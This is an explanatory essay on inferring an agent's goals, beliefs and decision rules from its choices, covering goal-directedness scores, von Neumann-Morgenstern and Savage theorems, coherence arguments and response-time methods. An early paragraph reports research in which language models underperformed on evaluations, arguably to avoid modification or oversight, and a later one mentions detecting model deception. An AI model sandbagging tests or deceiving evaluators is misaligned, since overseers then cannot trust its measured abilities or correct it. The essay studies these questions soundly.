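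The score may still not measure willingness. A model might be good at each step but bad at organising them, although in the transcripts the models nearly always had the right general plan. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained a model to answer briefly and finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal very well. Persistence is ambiguous too, because some of the weaker models took many measurements when they were stuck repeating the same output, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that counting measurements doesn't distinguish habit from deliberation.

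The method also assumes that systems perform as well as they can on the ability tests. A model that underperformed on them would get a lower ability estimate and therefore a higher goal-directedness score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites research in which models underperformed during evaluation, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. The paper argues that success becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as systems become more capable, because behaving well may be useful to a system with other goals.

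### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use variations on the mouse example to argue that measures of this kind depend on the observer. Three of the variations concern goals that the system can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. If a stone replaces the mouse, the stone can only stay where it is, which is trivially the best it can do. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

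MacDermott and colleagues' measure mostly handles these cases. They prove that a system scores 0 for any utility its actions can't affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may settle the case of the stone. They think the case of the black hole depends on what "affect" means, since the mouse does choose its route. But if every route has the same expected utility, the only policy the measure uses is the completely random one, so the score is 0 however one draws the diagram. The observer only has to decide whether the route or the time of arrival matters to the mouse. Everitt and colleagues' formula is undefined for the stone, because the stone's actual, random and best results are all the same, which makes the score 0 divided by 0.

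The case with no cheese in the grid is more awkward. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is then the highest score any mouse could get, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. A mouse that searches every corner and one that falls asleep both score 0. This fits MacDermott and colleagues' view that a low score may mean only a lack of evidence. An observer could learn more by putting cheese in the grid on some days and scoring the mouse over all the days together.

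Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Any goal can be narrowed by adding a condition. If the mouse's behaviour so far fits both the broader and the narrower goal, it may not show which one the mouse has. In CliffWorld, for example, the best-fitting goal was narrower than the real one. An experimenter can offer a different cheese or delay the meal, but each experiment separates only the goals the experimenter thought to compare. There are also proofs that even complete records of behaviour can leave several goals possible.

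They also consider two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer may depend on what the first mouse expects the second to think. Methods for analysing such situations exist, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measuring goals in groups, though a quantity can be hard to calculate and still have a definite value. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

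They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and different models may fit equally well. They would keep the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, but would prefer to observe how agents behave in realistic simulations without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They admit that a simulation may become outdated as people use the systems in new ways.

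This conclusion is correct if "objective" means independent of any choice of variables, goals and surroundings. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about their own test, in which a variable counts as a decision or a utility only relative to the other variables in the model. They call such a choice a frame. Within a frame, any two observers who agree on the mouse's options, utilities and record will calculate 0.19. Speed also depends on a frame of reference and can still be measured, but physicists have a formula for converting it from one frame to another. Nobody has yet found such a formula for goal-directedness.

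## What choices cannot tell apart

An observer who watched the mouse for long enough might learn its whole policy, meaning what it would do given any information. But several combinations of beliefs, utilities and decision rules can produce the same policy, and further watching can't distinguish between them. The theorems that connect choices to beliefs and utilities show how much a policy leaves undetermined.

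### Two representation theorems

The theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, from the 1940s, concerns choices between lotteries, which yield each outcome with a known probability. It applies to any agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
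- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gambles between A and C are better than B and others are worse.
- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both cases, and likewise for any other percentage.

For such an agent, there is a utility function that gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another exactly when the agent prefers the first. The function is unique up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

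An observer can find the numbers by offering gambles. Suppose the mouse prefers a whole cheese to a crumb and a crumb to nothing. The observer gives the cheese a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, then looks for the gamble between them that the mouse likes exactly as much as a crumb. If that gamble is a 30% chance of the cheese and a 70% chance of nothing, the crumb has a utility of 0.3. If the mouse meets the four conditions, the observer can use these utilities to predict its choices among all gambles over the three outcomes. The observer did this arithmetic, though, and the mouse may have calculated something similar or may have stored responses that happen to fit together.

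Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from preferences among acts, without assuming known probabilities. An act specifies an outcome for every state of the world. If the preferences meet Savage's conditions, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. Roughly, if someone would rather bet on rain than on a die showing a six, for the same prize, the theorem assigns rain a probability above one in six. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it shows that an observer can describe the choices as maximising something, but it doesn't show what produced them.

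Savage's conditions also cover choices that nobody will ever see. The agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one in which an umbrella keeps its owner dry if it rains and soaks them if it doesn't. Brafman and Tennenholtz call most such acts fictitious and prefer to work with the actions an agent can take, since these are all anyone can physically observe of an artificial agent's behaviour.

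### Trading beliefs against utilities

Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and hates getting wet. Omar thinks there is a 50% chance and minds getting wet much less. For both of them, carrying an umbrella on a dry day lowers utility by 1.

| | Chance of rain | Benefit of umbrella in rain | Cost if dry | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.2 | 8 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
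| Omar | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Ruth and Omar both take the umbrella because its expected benefit is twice its expected cost for each of them. If the umbrella leaked and gave only half the benefit, both would be indifferent. New information doesn't make their choices differ either. A forecast that triples the odds of rain raises the ratio of expected benefit to expected cost from 2 to 6 for both.

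An observer might offer each of them a choice between a pound if it rains and a pound if it stays dry. If a pound is worth the same to them in any weather, Ruth should bet on dry weather and Omar shouldn't care. But if Omar wants to spend the pound at an outdoor café and values it four times as much on a dry day, he will bet just as Ruth does.

The problem is general because expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities. If utilities may vary with the state, an observer can replace the probabilities *p* with any others, *q*, that rule out the same states, and compensate by changing the utilities:

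*u*′(*a*, *s*) = *u*(*a*, *s*) × *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)

Here *a* is the action and *s* is the state. Every action keeps its expected utility, so no choice changes. Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities because it assumes that the agent values an outcome equally in every state. The agent's choices can't confirm this assumption.

The same trade is possible without probabilities. Suppose a mouse follows maximin but ignores states it finds implausible. If the cat is asleep, going out is worth 3 and staying in is worth 1. If the cat is awake, going out is worth 0 and staying in is worth 1. The mouse thinks it implausible that the cat is awake, so it goes out, but it would stay in if it learned that the cat was awake. A second mouse takes both states seriously but adds 10 to the value of each option if the cat is awake. The worst result of going out is then 3 and the worst result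 of staying in is 1, so it goes out as well. If it learns that the cat is awake, it compares 10 with 11 and stays in. The two mice make the same choices, although the first doesn't believe that the cat is awake and the second allows for it but isn't worried.

Brafman and Tennenholtz show that this substitution always works if values can depend on both the action and the state. Degrees of plausibility therefore don't widen the range of behaviour that maximin can describe. They do if the utilities are fixed in advance, which is why the observer in the mental-level model had to assume what the robot wanted before ascribing beliefs to it.

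Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that theorems of this kind neither characterise degrees of belief and utilities nor justify maximising expected utility. An agent might not combine its beliefs and desires in the way the expected utility formula does. For example, it could store the number 0.04 for rain and take the square root before weighing its options. It would then make the same choices as an agent that stored 0.2 and used that number directly. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* considers several families of theories in which different representations determine the same preferences, and holds that not all of these representations are psychologically equivalent.

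The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accepts that the derived probabilities and utilities may not be the agent's own, but suggests that they are still the best explanation of the agent's choices. This is reasonable when the alternative is a contrived formula with a square root in it, but it helps less with Ruth and Omar, whose descriptions are equally simple. Other evidence might help. For example, if they have both lived for years in a place where it rains on one day in five, 20% is the more plausible belief for either of them.

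*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar problem with language models. When a new prompt leads a model to contradict an earlier statement, it may be unclear whether the model is lying or the prompt has changed its beliefs.

### One policy, several decision rules

Even an observer who knows an agent's beliefs may not be able to work out its decision rule. *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) compares four rules: maximin, minmax regret, maximax and the competitive ratio. Maximax picks the action whose best possible result is best. The competitive ratio resembles regret but uses division. For each action, the agent divides the best result available in each state by that action's result, then picks the action whose largest ratio is smallest. Computer scientists use this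 rule to judge algorithms that must act before seeing all their input.

The paper gives an example with four actions and two states. It could describe a gardener who must choose a crop before knowing what the summer will be like.

| Crop | Wet summer | Dry summer | Largest regret | Largest ratio | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 60 | 10 | 11 | 2.1 | Minmax regret |
| Potatoes | 40 | 20 | 30 | 1.75 | Competitive ratio |
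| Beans | 30 | 21 | 40 | 2.33 | Maximin |
| Watercress | 70 | 1 | 20 | 21 | Maximax |

An observer who knows these utilities can identify the rule from a single choice. An observer who doesn't know them and sees the gardener plant beans can't tell whether the gardener follows maximin with the values in the table, or minimises regret and values beans in a dry summer at 70. In the second case, the largest regrets are 60 for rice, 50 for potatoes, 40 for beans and 69 for watercress, so the gardener still plants beans. Both descriptions also rank the other three crops in the same order.

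Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that if a policy fits maximin, minmax regret or the competitive ratio under some utility function, it fits each of the other two rules under a different utility function. The result also covers generalised policies, which rank every action for every belief set, so an observer can't separate the rules by asking what the agent would do if its first choice were unavailable.

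The example shows how to convert maximin into minmax regret. In each state, the observer raises the value of the best action to the same high number, here 70. This doesn't change the maximin ranking, because the action was already the best in that state. The regret of every action in each state is now 70 minus its value there, so the action whose largest regret is smallest is also the action whose lowest value is highest. To convert minmax regret into maximin, the observer treats each regret as a negative utility. Regret and the competitive ratio are equivalent because taking logarithms turns ratios into differences.

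A policy fits all three rules exactly when it meets two conditions. The first is closure under unions, the test that the sweater policy passed. It requires that a preference that holds given each of two belief sets also holds given their union. When the sets don't overlap, this is much like Savage's sure-thing principle and is hard to object to. When they overlap, it implies that the agent doesn't care how many states favour an action. Suppose Alex likes only Swiss chocolate, but eats a bar whenever he has narrowed its origin to Switzerland and one other country, whichever country that is. He must then also eat a bar that could come from Switzerland or any of a dozen other countries.

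The second condition is a kind of transitivity for dislikes. Suppose someone prefers skiing to walking when it snows, prefers walking to skiing when it rains, and walks when it might snow or rain. They seem to dislike skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow. If they also dislike jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain, they should dislike jogging in warm weather more than walking in the snow. The corresponding condition for maximax compares likes instead of dislikes, so maximax fits a similar but not identical class of policies.

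These conditions let an observer use behaviour as evidence against a whole group of rules, even when the behaviour can't single out one of them. If Alex eats the bar when there are two possible countries and refuses it when there are three, none of the four rules fits, whatever his utilities are. A rule named after Leonid Hurwicz, which scores each action by a weighted average of its best and worst results, can violate closure under unions even for sets that don't overlap.

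The result also weakens a standard objection to maximin. Suppose one action yields 1 in each of a hundred states, and another yields 1,000 in ninety-nine of them and 0 in the last. Maximin picks the first action, which looks absurd. Brafman and Tennenholtz reply that this choice is absurd if the numbers are dollars, but that utilities have no meaning apart from a decision rule. If an observer derived the numbers by assuming that the agent follows maximin, they are just a description of what the agent chose. An observer therefore can't measure an agent's utilities independently and then use them to check whether the agent is too cautious.

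Still more rules fit when there are only two actions, as in the sweater policy that Brafman and Tennenholtz reproduced with maximin. Suppose the right choice is worth 4 in hot weather, 2 in cold weather and 1 in mild weather, and the wrong choice is always worth 0. Maximax and minmax regret then both reproduce the whole policy. So does maximising expected utility, if each kind of weather that the agent hasn't ruled out is equally likely. We therefore can't tell from the policy whether the wearer is a pessimist, an optimist or neither.

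The wearer could also follow a short checklist: "If it might be hot, leave the sweater at home. Otherwise, wear it if it might be cold." This covers all seven belief sets, and the wearer can follow it without considering or comparing the results of any choices. Every two-action policy that is closed under unions can be written as a checklist of this kind, in which the first listed state that the agent hasn't ruled out decides the action. Someone who knew the whole policy would still not know whether the wearer had deliberated or, if so, what they had compared.

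Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, gives a similar example with noughts and crosses. One program searches possible continuations for the best move, and another looks up its move in a table. They play identically until somebody changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then plays well, while the table loses to almost anyone. But the table loses only because it has no entries for the new game, and a larger table with entries for both games would play both well.

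### Planners and rewards

The four rules all assume an agent that is good at getting what it wants, and people often aren't. Someone who eats dessert every night may value it more than being thin, or may want to be thin but keep giving in. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without assuming that the agent is rational.

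The model represents a person as a planner and a reward function. The reward function gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. The observer already knows the policy perfectly, so further watching would add nothing. The observer has to find the planner and reward function that produced the policy.

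Any reward function at all is possible. Whatever the policy, some planner converts a given reward function into it, if only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. For a mouse that goes to the cheese, the pairs include:

- It wants cheese and plans well.
- It hates cheese and always picks the action that is worst by its own lights.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these movements regardless.
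- It gets a reward of 1 for each movement it in fact makes and 0 for any other, and picks whatever has the highest immediate reward.

Reversing the odds on the cheese, as Kenton and colleagues proposed, doesn't reveal a mouse that hates cheese but seeks the outcome it likes least. That mouse still goes wherever it expects the most cheese. This ambiguity is therefore harder to remove than the more familiar ones. If an agent plans perfectly, observing it in enough different environments determines its reward function up to the choice of units, but more environments may not help when nobody knows how well the agent plans.

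Preferring simpler pairs does not eliminate the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program can turn any pair into its opposite by adding only two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one in front of the planner. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that hates it are therefore almost equally simple to describe.

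The last two pairs on the list do even better. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. "It wants nothing and does this" is close to that minimum because it adds only a few lines to the policy. A realistic account of a person has to contain more than the policy, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number will offer more for goods if those digits are high, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each person and each product.

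Armstrong and Mindermann prove the parts about minus signs and degenerate pairs for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language that gives the realistic pair a one-character name, but that would build the answer into the language. Their claim that realistic pairs are more complex is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational and that the same person may give a different answer after hearing an argument. Some participants did so in a study of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory.

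A pair and its opposite may not always describe different agents. An engineer who relabels a machine's "benefit" as "cost" and changes "maximise" to "minimise" has not altered the machine. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to help. A helper who accepts the first description of the mouse will bring it cheese, and one who accepts the second will take the cheese away. If the helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever the helper does, the loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss.

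People judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone can't supply them. Dennett's intentional stance includes one, that a thing has the desires it ought to have. Another is that people are rational apart from random errors, but this is probably too strong because people's mistakes follow patterns. The hope is to find weaker assumptions that are still enough to identify the reward.

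### Whether all behaviour maximises something

The reward for doing whatever one actually does also appears in a debate about expected utility. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose preferences violate the theory's conditions will make choices that are bad by its own standards. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. Starting with an apple, they will pay a little each time to swap it for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for the original apple. Some people have argued from this that a very capable AI system would avoid such losses, would therefore maximise expected utility, and so would pursue goals.

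Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. For any policy, one can define a utility function over histories that adds 1 each time the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Over 100 steps, an agent that always follows the policy scores 100, and any other agent scores at most 99. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind, as does a program that always chooses the option beginning with the letter A. Neither seems to have a goal, and nobody can exploit them by offering trades. MacDermott and colleagues' measure had the same problem when the observer counted the system's own actions among its possible goals.

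The fruit trader can escape in the same way. Perhaps they enjoy swapping fruit and consider the money well spent. Katja Grace (2021) remarks in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that someone who flies to Paris and back doesn't feel cheated, even though the airline has taken their money and returned them to where they started.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rules out more behavior if outcomes are states of the world at a particular time instead of whole histories. *A simple toy coherence theorem* describes a case in which only the final state has value, and there a policy can fail to fit any strict preference among final states. Suppose a mouse with one move left goes to the left corner from its nest and to the right corner from its water bowl, though it could reach either corner from both. If only its final location matters, these choices make sense only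 if it is indifferent between the corners. If rewards along the way can also be chosen freely, any policy can again be made optimal.

Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utilities depend only on such snapshots, and points out that snapshots leave out some things people care about, as in the example of the traveller to Paris. The restriction may be sensible in a particular case, but it is one more assumption the observer has to make. Shah's conclusion is also fairly narrow. He accepts that a system containing an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a written-down function is likely to be simple, and he leaves open whether people will build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

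Grace accepts that no behaviour is impossible for a coherent agent but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. She says first that an argument can change how likely a behaviour is without ruling any out. She adds that coherence depends on the preferences an agent actually has, not on those an observer could invent to excuse its behaviour. A creature that twitches on the ground might be doing exactly what it wants. But if it wants something else and its desires conflict, it has a reason to change, and its behaviour may change as a result.

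Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there, and the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The couple who disagree will probably settle the matter and drive off. An observer who sees only two parked cars can't tell which is which, although the difference affects what will happen next.

She also expects coherence to push agents towards ordinary goals more often than towards strange ones. Suppose an agent sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen. If it buys at fifteen and sells at ten, it loses five blue balls each time. It could become consistent by coming to value that exact sequence of trades, but it is more likely to settle on a value of about twelve. It then wastes less and gets more of what it already wanted, so it looks more goal-directed. An observer who knows an agent has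 been through this process has some reason to prefer the ordinary description of its goals to the contrived one.

It is unclear how strong this reason is. AI Impacts notes that the pressure only affects an agent that can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough for it to matter, is motivated by that loss to become coherent, and can change its own preferences. The agent's makers might correct it instead. If it has no preferences apart from its tendency to behave in certain ways, the argument may not apply to it, and Grace concedes that it isn't obvious what an inner preference is. She also notes that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, although computers have sometimes done much faster what took people that long.

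## What richer records of choice can recover

A policy leaves out much of what an observer could record. A mouse may take longer over some turns than others, make more mistakes when the cheese is small, or respond to changes in the grid. Economists and AI researchers have proved that records like these can reveal an agent's preferences, its world model and how much effort thinking takes, even when single choices don't. Each proof needs its own assumptions, and few of the proofs concern how the agent reached its choice.

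### Choosing between menus

*A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2010) describes a host who tosses a coin to decide where to take a guest to dinner. One restaurant serves tuna and salmon, and the other serves filet mignon and ribeye. The guest can name a dish for each restaurant before the toss, or wait and choose afterward. A guest who finds it tiring to work out what they want will prefer to wait, because they then have to think about only one restaurant. Ergin and Sarver call this preference "aversion to contingent planning".

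Suppose that at each restaurant the guest would get 10 units of enjoyment from one dish and 4 from the other, but has to think to find out which is which. Thinking about one restaurant subtracts 2 units from the guest's total enjoyment.

| | Thinks about neither | Thinks about one | Thinks about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses after the toss | 7 | 8 | – |
| Chooses before the toss | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |

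A guest who waits does best to think and gets 8, while one who has to decide in advance does best to guess and gets 7. If thinking took no effort, both arrangements would be worth 10 and the guest wouldn't mind when they chose.

To apply the theorem, the observer needs to know how the guest ranks every possible menu, including menus of lotteries over dishes, but doesn't need to see what the guest finally orders. A model of costly thinking can reproduce the ranking exactly when it meets five conditions:

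- The guest can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Small changes to a menu make only a small difference to its place in the ranking.
- Adding a dish never makes a menu worse.
- If the guest likes one menu at least as much as another, they also like it at least as much as having to plan for both.
- If the guest's choice counts only with some fixed probability, and they otherwise get a set meal, changing the set meal doesn't change which menu they prefer.

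The third condition excludes people who would rather not see the dessert list. Ergin and Sarver leave temptation and regret for other models.

An observer can compare the effort of thinking with its benefit when the probability in the last condition varies. Suppose the host may ignore the guest's choice between tuna and salmon and serve soup instead. Thinking improves the choice by 3 units on average, but the effort subtracts 2 units whether or not the host follows the choice. Thinking is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the choice counts is above 2/3. If the observer plots the value of the arrangement against this probability, the line bends upwards at 2/3, which shows that the effort offsets two-thirds of the benefit.

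Ergin and Sarver prove that the ranking determines the costs of all the useful ways of thinking, up to the choice of units and a constant. But for what the guest would learn, it determines only the probability of each taste multiplied by its strength. In one of their examples, thinking reveals either a strong liking for the first of three dishes (probability 1/3, with utility 2 against −1 for each of the others) or a mild dislike of it (probability 2/3, with −1 against 0.5). In another, it reveals either a mild liking (probability 2/3, with 1 against −0.5) or a strong dislike (probability 1/3, with −2 against 1). Multiplying probability by utility gives the same results in both examples, so the two guests rank all menus the same way. Ruth and Omar's choices about umbrellas were indistinguishable for the same reason.

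A guest who prefers to wait probably expects to do some thinking, since someone who always orders the same dish gains nothing by waiting. But the guest may plan to ask the waiter, or may follow a rule of never deciding early. In the model, the guest also works out how much thinking is worthwhile, which itself takes thought, and so on without end. Ergin and Sarver reply that their formula describes the guest's choices and doesn't have to describe a calculation. They add that the simpler model can reproduce the menu ranking of a guest who also deliberates about how much to deliberate. We therefore can't tell from the ranking how many levels of deliberation there are, or whether there are any.

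### Mistakes when the observer knows the answer

A mouse that looks for cheese in the wrong corner may have reasoned badly, or it may not have found sniffing more carefully worthwhile. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) gives a test for whether a pattern of mistakes fits the second explanation. The observer has to know where the cheese is each time, how often it is on each side, and what each result is worth to the mouse. They then record how often the mouse goes left or right for each position of the cheese, and repeat this with different stakes.

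The test has two conditions. The first, "no improving action switches", checks how the mouse uses the information it has. On the occasions when the mouse takes a particular action, no other action should have done better on average. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a piece on the left is worth 1 and a piece on the right is worth 2. Whichever side the cheese is on, the mouse goes to the correct side 60% of the time. When it goes left, it gets 0.6 on average, but by going right on those same occasions it would have got 0.8 (0.4 × 2). It therefore fails the test, and would do better to ignore what it smells and always go right.

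The second condition, "no improving attention cycles", concerns how the mouse divides its attention between problems. Suppose the cheese is now worth the same on either side, but is worth 1 on some days and 3 on others. The mouse knows which kind of day it is, and finds the cheese 80% of the time on low-value days and 70% on high-value days.

| | Low-value day | High-value day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
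| As observed | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 2.9 |
| With attention swapped | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 3.1 |

Swapping would leave the total cost of attention unchanged, because the mouse would still use each level of accuracy once. It would gain 0.2 whatever those costs are, so no assumption about them can make its behaviour optimal. With more than two problems, the condition also rules out gains from reassigning levels of attention among three or more of them.

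If a mouse meets both conditions, some cost of attention makes its mistakes optimal, and the observer can put limits on that cost. Suppose the mouse finds the cheese 70% of the time on low-value days, when it is worth 1, and 80% of the time on high-value days, when it is worth 3. The extra accuracy would gain the mouse 0.1 on a low-value day, and the mouse forgoes it, so it must cost at least 0.1. It can't cost more than 0.3, which is what the mouse gains from it on a high-value day. If the mouse is also 70% accurate when the cheese is worth 2, the extra accuracy must cost at least 0.2.

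These limits hold only if attention takes the same effort on every kind of day. If the high-value cheese is a bigger piece with a stronger smell, the mouse may do better without trying harder. The experimenter should therefore vary how much the mouse wants the cheese while keeping the smell constant.

Even then, a mouse can pass without weighing effort against reward. A mouse that finds the cheese 75% of the time, whatever the cheese is worth, meets both conditions because swapping its attention between days would change nothing. The observer can describe it as finding greater accuracy not worth the effort, but it may be unable to smell any better. A mouse that sniffs harder by reflex when hungry can also pass. The test can, however, rule out optimal attention, given the assumed utilities.

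### How long a choice takes

People often choose differently when they face the same options again. Economists usually model this by supposing that each option's utility fluctuates and that a person picks whichever option has the higher utility at the time. On this model, the person prefers the option with the higher average utility. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time will tell* that, without further assumptions about the fluctuations, this may not be the option they choose more often.

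In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, someone chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Their attitude to risk varies, and they take the certain amount 60% of the time. The difference in utility is at most 0.83 when they prefer the certain amount, but can be as large as 2.31 when they prefer the gamble. The gamble therefore has the higher average utility, by about 0.05, although they choose it less often.

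This result depends on counting the certain amount as worth 1 on every occasion. If we instead count the gamble as worth 1 on every occasion, the certain amount has the higher average utility. The choices are the same on either scale, so an observer needs more than the choices to compare utilities across occasions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times, assuming that a person chooses faster when the difference in utility at the moment of choice is larger.

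Their condition for concluding that someone prefers *x* to *y* is

(1 − *p*) × *F*ᵧ(*t*) ≤ *p* × *F*ₓ(*t*) for every time *t*.

Here *p* is the share of trials in which the person chooses *x*, and *F*ₓ(*t*) is the share of those choices that take no longer than *t*. *F*ᵧ(*t*) is the same for *y*. In other words, whatever time limit the observer picks, the person has chosen *x* within it at least as often as *y*. For example, these could be the results of 100 choices between an apple and a pear:

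| Time limit | Apple chosen by then | Pear chosen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 5 |
| 2 seconds | 40 | 20 |
| None | 60 | 40 |

If the same holds for all the time limits in between, the person prefers apples. Each limit corresponds to a difference in utility, and the table shows that differences at least that large favour the apple more often than the pear. Since this is true for differences of every size, the average difference must favour the apple too. The observer doesn't need to know which time corresponds to which difference. If the person had chosen the pear 20 times within the first second, the condition would fail and the record wouldn't show which fruit they prefer.

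With stronger assumptions, the observer can predict choices that nobody has seen. Suppose the fluctuations are symmetric, and the person usually chooses apples over pears slowly and apples over plums quickly. Apples must then be only a little better than pears and much better than plums, so the person prefers pears to plums. To make this comparison, the observer should use a particular percentile of the response times instead of their average. If the person chooses the apple over the pear 80% of the time, the apple's advantage is below zero 20% of the time, so by symmetry it is more than twice its average 20% of the time. Those cases are the fastest quarter (0.2/0.8) of the apple choices, so the 25th percentile of the times for the apple is how long the person takes when the advantage is exactly twice its average. If the fluctuations also follow the same pattern for every pair of fruits,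 the observer can calculate how often the person will choose a pear over a plum.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their condition recovers the right preferences from data generated by drift-diffusion models. In these models, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. Comparing options in this way is closer to deliberation than looking up an answer. But the theorem doesn't require choices to come from such a process, and a machine could produce the same response times by looking up each answer and waiting before giving it.

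Habits may also mislead the observer. Someone might grab cake within half a second whenever they act without thinking, and slowly choose fruit whenever they stop to consider. Under the theorem, each quick choice counts as a sign of a strong preference for cake, but the person may simply not have compared the options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate the interpretation of response times. An observer therefore needs some idea of how the person chooses before inferring what they want from response times.

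### Responses to interventions

An observer can also change the agent's surroundings, tell the agent what has changed, and see how it responds. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent's responses to enough such changes reveal how its surroundings work.

Take a doctor who has to choose between two treatments. Treatment A cures 90% of patients with a hidden condition and 20% of those without it, while treatment B cures half of the patients in either group. The doctor can't tell who has the condition, but an experimenter running a simulated hospital sets the share of patients who have it, α, and tells the doctor what it is. The two treatments cure equally many patients when

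0.9α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.5, which gives α = 3/7, or about 0.43.

A doctor who wants to cure as many patients as possible gives B when α is below 0.43 and A when it is above. An observer who knows that B cures half the patients, and sees the doctor switch at 0.43, learns something about how well the doctor expects A to work. But one switch point gives only one equation, which is not enough to determine both of A's expected cure rates. Rates of 0.9 and 0.2 fit it, and so do 0.8 and 0.275.

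Richens and Everitt assume that the observer already knows the utility of each action in each state of the world (here, the cure rates), and they use switch points to find the probabilities of those states. Suppose the observer wants to know how smoking affects the condition. The experimenter makes a share *q* of the simulated patients smoke, lets the condition develop naturally in them, and ensures that the rest don't have it. If the doctor switches when *q* is 0.54, the share of smokers who develop the condition must be about 0.8, because 0.54 × 0.8 is 0.43. If a similar experiment gives 0.3 for patients prevented from smoking, the doctor's choices reflect a model in which smoking raises the risk from 0.3 to 0.8. The observer has recovered a causal relationship because the experimenter decided who smoked.

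The theorem extends this method to problems with many variables. The observer needs the agent's policy under every "local intervention", which changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or reversing it. The observer also needs the policy under every random mixture of these interventions and when some of the agent's usual information is hidden. The theorem assumes that the agent's action doesn't affect the other variables that determine its utility, and that no single policy is best for every set of probabilities.

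For almost all problems that meet these assumptions, an optimal agent's responses determine every causal link and probability that matters to its utility. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the results vary but not their average. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer can recover an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt tested the method in simulations with randomly generated environments and two hidden variables. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for every intervention.

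Savage's theorem also derives beliefs from choices, but those beliefs may be badly wrong, because an agent can choose consistently from a false model. Richens and Everitt's method recovers an approximately true model because they assume that the agent does well under every intervention. We can therefore learn little from it about what an incompetent doctor believes.

They conclude that a sufficiently adaptable agent must have learned a causal model, and explain that its policy is "informationally equivalent" to one, so anyone who knew the whole policy could work out the model. The agent need not consult a model when it acts. Levine points out that the theorem leaves open how the agent represents the model, or whether it does so at all. As in noughts and crosses, a large enough table of responses could do as well as the doctor without comparing the treatments, although somebody or something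 would have had to put the information in it.

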